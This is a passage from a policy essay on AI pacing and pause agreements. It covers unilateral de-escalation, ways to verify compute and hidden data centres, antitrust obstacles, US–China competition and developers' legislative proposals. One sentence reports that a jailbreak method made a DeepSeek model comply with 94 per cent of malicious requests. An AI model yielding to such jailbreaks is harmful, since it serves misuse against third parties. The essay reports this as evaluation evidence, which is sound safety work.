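However, the pledge has the same weakness as the test ban, because too few signatures at any one laboratory would release everybody else. The post's provisional list includes seven laboratories, two of them Chinese. The author asks whether a version without the Chinese researchers would work, since they may face worse than losing their jobs. Foreign researchers in the United States also take a risk, because someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author also admits having no risk-free way to check a work email address without alerting the employer.

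No court would make a researcher keep the promise, so the signatories could rely only on one another's word and the embarrassment of breaking it in public. A commenter on the post objected that progress may come to depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it less.

### Steps that one side can begin

Pelham can also start without any agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States to wind down the arms race on its own initiative. It would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whether or not the Soviet Union promised anything, and invite one in return. Each step had to be easy to check and small enough that the country could still defend itself. The next step could be larger if the Soviet Union reciprocated, but if it took advantage, the United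 States would resist and then try again.

The payoffs in the table show why small steps help. Suppose Pelham and Dunmore divide a pause into ten steps, each worth a tenth of those payoffs. If Pelham takes a step and Dunmore ignores it, Pelham loses 0.2, whereas it would lose 2 by making the full pause alone. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, Dunmore gains only 0.1 by cheating on a step, and it loses 0.2 on every later step if Pelham then gives up. Dunmore therefore comes out ahead by cheating only on the last step, so the two should not decide in advance which step will be the last.

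Something close to Osgood's plan happened in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty, which would probably have taken years.

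The circumstances were unusually favourable. Both countries kept enough long-range missiles to deter an attack, and many of the weapons they gave up had lost much of their purpose with the end of the Cold War. Bush also wanted to act fast to get Soviet warheads under secure control while the country was falling apart. There were no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised. An AI company that delays its best model, by contrast, gives up something it badly wants, and its rivals may doubt that the delay is real.

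Still, a developer can take this route without anyone's permission. It can choose an opening step small enough for its lead to absorb, such as publishing its computing records or delaying one training run by a few weeks, and say what it hopes to see in return. When Anthropic offered outside evaluators access and OpenAI said it would match the offer, the exchange roughly followed this pattern, though it slowed neither company down.

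### What inspectors could see

Outside evaluators working inside a company are the most developed form of verification. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called this the key step for checking any promise about pace and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, pointed out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

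Evaluators at Dunmore could find out whether it had really postponed a training run and what its researchers were doing instead. But they would miss a project in a building they didn't know about, or work that Dunmore had passed to a partner abroad. They would also depend on Dunmore's goodwill. The Associated Press quoted Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution as saying that until companies settle and publish their commitments, such auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That contract gives Accenture a financial reason to be lenient.

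Some of the 28 ways Scher lists to verify limits on research would make evaluators harder to fool. For example, five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign a statement that no prohibited work was happening, and anyone who exposed a secret project could receive a reward. Dunmore would then need many more people to lie for it.

Compute records show what a company's chips have been doing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, described several kinds in a 2026 report on pacing. Inspectors can infer from a data centre's metered power use whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. They can also rerun a small sample of the work and check the results against those the company reported. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw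 evidence of what it did.

These records could show that Dunmore had stopped large training runs, but only in the data centres it declared. They could also miss important small experiments run elsewhere. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. A company could therefore spend a pause improving its methods and train a much better model the week the pause ended. It would still have to guess which methods worked on a large scale, because many that do well in small tests fail in larger ones.

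Chip-based checks would build verification into the hardware. A chip might prove what it had run without revealing the company's secrets, stop working unless somebody renewed its licence, or exchange data with other chips too slowly for them to train a large model together. These checks would miss older chips without the feature, chips outside the scheme, and chips whose owners had tampered with them. They are also some way from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that treaty proposals depend on mechanisms "that do not yet exist at governance grade". IFP estimated that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. Until the technology improves, inspectors can switch the chips off and check that they stay off.

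All three methods can miss computers that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how large a hidden data centre could be. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. In a test, one automated system found every facility above that level and missed all four below it. A much smaller cluster of a hundred H100s fits in a shipping container. Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search. Inspectors could not rule out a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if its owner was trying to hide it.

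How much this matters depends on what the parties have agreed to stop. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to complete a prohibited training run, assuming they run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| Hidden cluster | To reach 10²⁴ operations | To reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | nearly 10 months |
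| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 4 weeks |

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is lower than the amount used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Someone could secretly exceed it in three days with a cluster that satellites might miss, which is why the draft treaty also controls clusters of more than 16 chips. A six-month pause on runs above 10²⁶ operations is much easier to check, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could not finish such a run before the pause ended, and hiding ten times as many chips would be difficult. A developer's claim that nobody could verify a pause may be true of a permanent worldwide ban but false of a six-month pause among four companies, especially if all four are in the same country. IFP thinks a government might already be able to enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, without new technology.

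The comparison will get worse over time because better methods let developers produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. A useful limit therefore has to fall, and smaller clusters start to matter. Over the longer term, verification therefore depends on controlling new chips. This approach is fairly promising because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines needed to print their finest details.

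IFP also proposed a consortium of government and industry to develop verification, with a contest in which teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected. IFP estimated that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. A frontier developer could pay for that by itself. If a developer says that only the lack of verification keeps it from pausing, others can reasonably ask what it has spent on developing it.

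### Antitrust law

Pelham's contract has a legal problem as well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds, typically including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed out that rivals who pause together are, on the face of it, agreeing to keep products off the market.

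The rule of reason might not protect it either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't their customers. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages if the company loses, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

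The antitrust risk depends on the design. Felstead compared versions of the scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers pause when a model fails a safety test. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If they all sign a contract to pause, the risk is high. In an intermediate version, each company signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. That is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. This is a problem for Pelham because the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause binding also prove that the companies agreed to it. A court will not enforce a contract that the Sherman Act forbids, so Pelham would lose the enforcement that made signing safe.

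In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The claim may well fail, because executives who each say that a slowdown would be good have not thereby agreed to one. But the lawsuit shows that the companies' caution about coordinating is not just a pretext.

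Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by asking the Department of Justice for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2020 it told Eli Lilly and several other drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make COVID-19 antibody treatments. But that plan was meant to increase supply, whereas a pause would reduce it. A favourable letter also doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and the department can later decide to challenge the plan. Felstead suggested that the department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidance on when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason.

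The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees certain joint ventures review under the rule of reason and can spare them triple damages. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that the Act offers only partial protection. An agreement not to do research also fits poorly under a law meant for research ventures. Congress could go further by passing a specific exemption for AI safety agreements, or it could order every developer to stop at a stated threshold. Felstead considers such an order the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near future.

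Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging, and will require government support", which is compatible with Altman's remark that work on safety need not wait for an exemption. Each company can test its models, admit evaluators and delay its own training without consulting anyone, so the lack of an exemption does not excuse a failure to do these things. Despite Altman's confidence, a joint limit on training may need government support to be lawful.

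Critics distrust the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for the technology "behind an antitrust waiver". According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some legislators and regulators also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies. These concerns are a good reason to keep an exemption narrow, so that it would be of little use to a company that wanted cover for ordinary collusion. It could apply only to limits on the largest training runs, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, require the companies to publish their terms, let officials attend the talks, and expire after a year or two.

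Antitrust law also allows a developer to pause alone, or to take a first step and invite others to follow. Rivals may campaign together for a law that would bind them all, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that companies do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking for legislation. A developer can therefore cite antitrust law as a reason for not signing a private agreement to pause, but not for failing to ask the authorities to allow one.

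## Keeping a democratic lead or seeking agreement with China

Even if Congress exempted a safety pause from antitrust law and every American developer joined, laboratories in China would not be part of it. According to the democratic lead argument, companies in democracies must stay ahead in AI because an authoritarian lead would be worse than the risks of racing. A developer that accepts this argument can say that, without China, seeking a slowdown was pointless and slowing down would have been dangerous.

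The argument has four premises.

1. AI will soon be a main source of military and economic power.
2. An authoritarian state that led in AI could entrench repression at home and dominate other countries.
3. China is close enough behind to take the lead if American companies slow down by much.
4. China would refuse a joint slowdown, or cheat on one.

A developer needs the fourth premise to explain why it did not seek an agreement with China. Without that premise, the danger of a Chinese lead is a reason to ask China to slow down too.

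### From the 2024 essay to the 2026 proposals

Amodei gave an early version of the argument in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing. This would be a kind of agreement, but the adversaries would accept it because they had fallen behind.

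Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition might go. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models by 2028, and in the worse one they are only a few months ahead. The paper argues that repressive governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforcement, and that AI could remove this limit. It also warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without adequate safety work.

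The following month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He again proposed a coalition whose members would share chips and deny them to adversaries. Less friendly countries could join later if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. China's government could hardly do so without changing how it rules, so Amodei was not offering China an agreement to limit AI development jointly.

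"We Must Pace the Frontier" came closer to such an offer in September. In its third step, Amodei asked democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The agreements he considered ranged from a ban on making biological weapons, the easiest, to a speed limit on self-improving AI, the hardest. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also raised the idea of a worldwide pause but called agreement on one unlikely.

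In the second part of the essay, from November, Amodei wanted the United States to pursue safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

OpenAI has used the argument for somewhat different purposes. In March 2025, responding to a White House request for proposals for a national AI plan, it warned that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. It supported keeping advanced chips from China, but it also cited Chinese competition as a reason to shield developers from state AI laws and to let them train on copyrighted material. Anthropic's reply to the same request put more weight on chip controls and government testing of models, and Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws. Both companies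 argue from competition with China, but they disagree about which rules it gives reason to reject.

### How much slowing a lead would allow

In May, Anthropic wrote that American frontier systems were estimated to be "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. In November, according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. ChinaTalk estimates six or seven months, at the lower end of that range. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially in terms of how well Chinese companies could push the frontier themselves after overtaking American ones. Because these sources favour different policies, their rough agreement is some evidence for the estimates, but outsiders can compare only the models that companies let them see.

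The size of the lead limits how long one side can safely delay. Suppose American companies working at full speed would reach some dangerous capability in January 2028, and Chinese companies would reach it nine months later. The Americans could delay until October 2028 without falling behind. Amodei accepts this limit. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as warning that Chinese projects will overtake the democracies if the democracies slow down by more than their lead.

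But Amodei also wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is six to twelve months, the democracies can gain a year at most by slowing down alone. That would use up their whole lead and put them in the close race that Anthropic warns about. On Amodei's figures, then, they need an agreement with China to gain two years safely, unless they can greatly extend their lead.

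This calculation may be too pessimistic. As the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on. ChinaTalk's estimates of the gap also support this. A month's delay in America might therefore shorten the lead by less than a month.

President Trump takes the opposite view of slowing down. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he has said "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, any slowdown helps China. A slowdown would probably narrow America's lead, but it need not end it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that concrete safety demands would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent, at a time when America had about ten times as much computing power as China. That estimate doesn't cover a long pause by one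 country, which would reduce the lead much more. The article notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one.

The lead argument also concerns countries rather than individual companies. In the same November essay, Amodei said American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped for six weeks, OpenAI or Google would still be ahead of China, so the democracies would lose little of their lead. A company needs a different argument to justify refusing to pause alone, perhaps that the other American companies are careless. The lead argument is a better reason to oppose a long slowdown of the whole American industry.

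### What the lead is a lead in

Anthropic divides the competition into four parts: building the most capable models, adopting AI at home, selling it abroad, and keeping society stable while the economy changes. It considers the models most important, but says China could make up for weaker models by using them more quickly and widely. This weakens the case against a pause in training, because American companies and government agencies could keep adopting existing models during the pause.

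A broader definition of the lead also makes it harder to say when it is big enough. Qian, who studies AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead America needed to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or winning. Qian thinks they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. If a bigger lead is always better, the democracies will never feel able to use it to slow down.

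Anthropic's better scenario for 2028 has this problem. In it, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and companies are still releasing much more capable models. Anthropic writes that this gives democracies breathing room to set the rules, but doesn't say when anyone would slow down. Amodei had been more specific in a 2025 interview. According to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he wanted to keep a two-year lead through chip controls and use part of that time for safeguards.

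A developer could make that offer precise, for example by offering to accept a nine-month delay once the lead reached eighteen months. Others could then hold the developer to that offer, as they could hold Pelham to its published terms. Without a figure, a promise to slow down when the lead is long enough is like Pelham's promise to pause "if everyone else did".

An American lead also protects democracy only if Americans use it democratically. Amodei recognises this. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he opposes any use of AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. In his June essay, he doubted that either governments or companies could safely have complete control of AI. These worries don't make an American lead equivalent to a Chinese one, but they reduce the safety a developer can claim to gain by racing for it.

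### Chip controls as an obstacle to agreement

Suppose Marta, locked in the cellar, asks the guards to tie Joel's hands because she thinks he is dangerous, and later says there was no point in asking him to push the door. She may be right by then, but partly because of her own request. Critics could make the same objection to a company that campaigns for dominance over China and then says China will never cooperate.

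The companies' own texts partly support this view. Amodei has proposed keeping chips from China and isolating its government, and according to The Decoder he wrote in January 2026 of using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that reads this has reason to see a proposed speed limit on AI development as a trap that could preserve American superiority.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the government newspaper China Daily called the proposal an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance" and keep investors interested in American AI. China Daily pointed to the restrictions on Nvidia chips and to Amodei's accusations that Chinese laboratories had copied Claude's abilities. It also compared coordination among the American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the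 guest list is announced". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai was less scornful but also looked for a strategic motive, connecting the proposal with Anthropic's defence work and lobbying. It noted that the company's conditional pause would need both the United States and China to take part.

American companies have been warning about China for years. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which recounts his remarks, argues that such warnings have damaged international cooperation.

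Still, no single company created the rivalry. In 2017, before Anthropic existed, China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and three American administrations have supported controls on chips. The International Law Commission denies a plea of necessity only to a state that contributed substantially to the emergency. A company that testifies for chip controls has probably not contributed substantially to China's reluctance. It would be harder to excuse a company that had opposed talks or worked to make any agreement unacceptable.

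### Chip controls as leverage

Anthropic sees no conflict between the controls and the talks, and says engagement with China on safety is most promising when America has a large advantage. Amodei said in the 2025 interview that if the two countries were evenly matched, America would have to worry both about what China was building and about being dominated by China, which would leave no good options. A lead would give America bargaining power and time to make its models safer.

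The controls could matter to China. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee in written testimony that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at Chinese laboratories have complained about a shortage of chips. China Daily replied that the controls had failed, citing the success of cheaper models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi. Anthropic attributes that success to smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and the copying of American models.

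This is a good case that chip controls put pressure on China, but that pressure gives China a reason to accept a speed limit only if accepting one would get the controls eased. Amodei's phrase about "holding the line" suggests that he doesn't want to trade them away. That is understandable, since more chips would help China catch up, especially if it then broke the agreement. But the United States could make an intermediate offer, such as allowing a limited number of chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and stopping the supply if China exceeded the agreed limits.

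The nuclear precedents are mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The SALT talks, which Amodei mentions, began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was close to matching America in long-range missiles. Both cases suggest that a country far behind may prefer to catch up before it accepts limits. But the United States was building a missile defence system during SALT, and President Nixon's officials argued that this gave the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. The two countries agreed in 1972 to restrict such systems. The American system was useful in the negotiations at least partly because the United States was prepared to give most of it up.

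A company can campaign for chip controls and still sincerely want an agreement. To show that it means the controls as leverage, it should say what China could do to have them eased, or at least what it would support offering instead. A developer that wants the largest possible lead and names no terms has much less right to complain that China won't negotiate.

### The talks that began in September

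China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, alongside the United States, and announced a Global AI Governance Initiative the same year. In 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. China's proposals emphasise shared standards and developing countries' access to AI more than limits on how fast anyone builds it. However, according to Tom's Hardware, Chinese regulators have warned that AI may go beyond human control and that its development needs monitoring.

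After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House statement called AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese statement kept the usual term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are otherwise nearly identical. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The summit also produced a deal to cut tariffs, so one cannot conclude that chip controls alone made China willing to talk.

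In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had begun this work. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges fall well short of an agreement to limit the pace of AI development. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two countries to discuss pacing itself.

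Even the incident channel needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations between the countries would allow. He said China was near enough to the American frontier to believe it could catch up.

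McGuire's view is the best support here for the claim that China would refuse a speed limit. But the dialogue shows that China will discuss the risks. A company can't treat China's criticism of Amodei's essay as a refusal of terms that the American government never offered. The China Daily article mocked the proposal, but it also welcomed the planned dialogue and called for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone. Although an American company can't negotiate for its government, it can draft terms for the talks, offer technical help and ask officials to put pacing on the agenda.

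### Whether anyone could check on China

*Silly* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, calls it "national suicide" to rely on China to honour a ban on using AI for biological weapons. It asks how America would detect a violation, since researchers can work on closed networks and AI produces nothing like a nuclear explosion, which instruments can detect from abroad.

American companies are easier to check than Chinese ones in some ways. Courts can order them to hand over records, employees can speak to journalists, and several companies have agreed to admit outside evaluators. American inspectors would have far less access to a Chinese laboratory, and its employees would take greater risks by talking to them. The Chinese government can probably order its companies to stop more easily than the American government can, but other countries would still need to know whether it had.

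Some agreements are harder to verify than others. A ban on biological weapons may be the easiest to negotiate, but it is among the hardest to verify because a small team could break it with an existing model. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. SALT, by contrast, limited missile launchers largely because satellites could count them. Satellites can also find large data centres, so a limit on the biggest training runs is the closest equivalent to SALT.

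The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November for American law would be harder to check. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Satellite images can't show whether a laboratory is obeying that rule. Developers who want China to join a speed limit therefore have a reason to base it on computing power that outsiders can observe, as well as on what researchers do inside the laboratory.

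Chip controls also affect how easily an agreement could be verified. If China makes and imports few advanced chips, inspectors have fewer to trace. But if China cannot buy chips legally, it has more reason to smuggle them or make its own, and smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from records. A monitored legal supply might be easier to verify than a ban that is widely evaded.

### Whether an authoritarian lead would be worse than losing control

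Suppose a one-sided slowdown would reduce the chance of people losing control of AI by 5 percentage points but increase the chance of an authoritarian lead by 10. If nothing else matters, the slowdown is worthwhile only if an authoritarian lead would be less than half as bad as losing control.

Loss of control could kill everyone, and Infobae reports that one of Anthropic's safety chiefs puts the chance of AI doing so above 10 per cent. A dictatorship would leave people alive, and dictatorships have fallen before. Amodei replies that AI could make repression permanent by removing the soldiers and police officers who might refuse orders. That possibility is serious, and it makes an authoritarian lead much worse than an ordinary shift of power between countries. Extinction still seems clearly worse, because nobody would be left to recover from it.

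The two dangers also overlap, because a careless Chinese company could take the lead and then lose control of its systems. Anthropic says that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Those figures are worrying, but the test measures how easily people can misuse a model, not how likely its makers are to lose control of it. If American companies lost control first, their lead would give democracies no power over the technology.

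A joint slowdown largely avoids this choice. If both countries slow down and can verify that the other is doing so, they can reduce the risk of losing control of AI without handing the lead to either. The argument for keeping a democratic lead is therefore much stronger against slowing down alone than against seeking a joint slowdown. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes seriously the danger of unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes, but still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI when safety requires it.

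Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Chinese participation would remove only the first. If he would still refuse for the other two reasons, then China's unwillingness to join is not what prevents Anthropic from pausing, and by Goodin's test the company cannot use it as an excuse. The excuse is stronger for a speed limit, because Amodei has said he wants China to join one.

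## What developers have asked governments to do

An American developer can't propose terms to the Chinese government, but it can ask the US government to restrain its American rivals. Under the standard in the Washington State cases, which is fairer than the one in *Schoon*, the developer keeps its excuse if it asked sincerely and without success. It must ask for something that would relieve the pressure it complains of, and it must not undermine that request elsewhere. Likewise, the courier would not meet the standard by asking the police to repair a street lamp, or by asking them to protect her brother while paying for a campaign to close the police station.

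### From testing rules to a speed limit

In June 2026, Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Those companies would have to test their models for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), publish a summary of the results and have an independent evaluator review them. The government could block the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

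Anthropic was asking for rules that would bind Anthropic itself, including a strong power to block releases. But that power covered only deployment, so a company could still train as fast as it liked and use an unreleased model to help build the next. If Dunmore did that, Pelham would feel nearly the same pressure as before, though the prospect of a blocked release might make Dunmore's investors more cautious.

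Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published their own plans around the same time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared each plan to an existing regulator.

| Author | Model for the new body | Who would run it | How it would restrain developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The FAA, which regulates American aviation | A federal agency | It could block a release from its first day |
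| Hassabis | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | An organisation that the industry funds and the government oversees | Voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling |
| Altman | The IAEA, the international nuclear watchdog | An international forum led by the United States | It would certify companies and countries, and could deny them access to models and markets |

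All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. None of their plans, as Axios describes them, would limit the pace of training. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Competition law lets companies lobby together, so developers whose views are this close could back a single bill.

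*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by AI company employees in July, asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The companies stated their official positions less formally. According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages supporting the letter, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

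Granting this request in full would not have required anyone to slow down. A limit on the pace of AI development is of little use if nobody can measure that pace, but companies can develop many of the necessary tools without the government. John Schulman, one of the signatories and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

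On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, published in the newsletter amuseonx, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), called the bill's rules the strongest yet proposed at the federal level.

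The bill would make large developers publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo yearly audits. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their plans were adequate, including for models they used only internally. The government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent. These might stop a race at its most dangerous point, but the bill as introduced would do little to slow one before then.

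Amodei finally asked for a limit on speed in the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles for a law.

1. Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block dangerous training, internal use or releases.
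3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set thresholds of capability, and could stop companies from training or deploying models beyond them unless safety had improved to match.

The fourth and fifth principles would relieve the pressure directly. If Pelham finished a much more capable model on 1 January and the required wait were 90 days, its researchers couldn't use that model to develop the next one until 1 April. Waiting without the law would set Pelham back three months relative to Dunmore, but the law would make Dunmore wait just as long after its own breakthrough, so Pelham could accept the delay.

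Amodei gave no values for the thresholds, and the agency would have to define "much more capable" so that companies could not avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps. Those gaps are forgivable, since he called the principles an "early outline". The delay in making the request is harder to excuse, because Anthropic had been building frontier models for years before Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a legal limit on the pace of development.

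### State laws and federal preemption

State legislators had proposed binding rules for the companies well before this. California's SB 1047, of 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it in a letter to its author, Scott Wiener, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to remove the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted some of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Newsom vetoed it.

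Anthropic now wants regulators to be able to act before a disaster, which is at odds with its 2024 letters. It can reply that the models have become much more dangerous. Developers are entitled to change their minds, but a company that helped narrow an early law has a weaker claim that the authorities left it unprotected.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI did not endorse it and had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they met certain federal or European standards. That December, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it while asking for a national standard.

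These laws make dangerous conduct easier to see, but they don't limit how fast developers build AI. They also don't guarantee that developers will be candid. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but still works from a separate document, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

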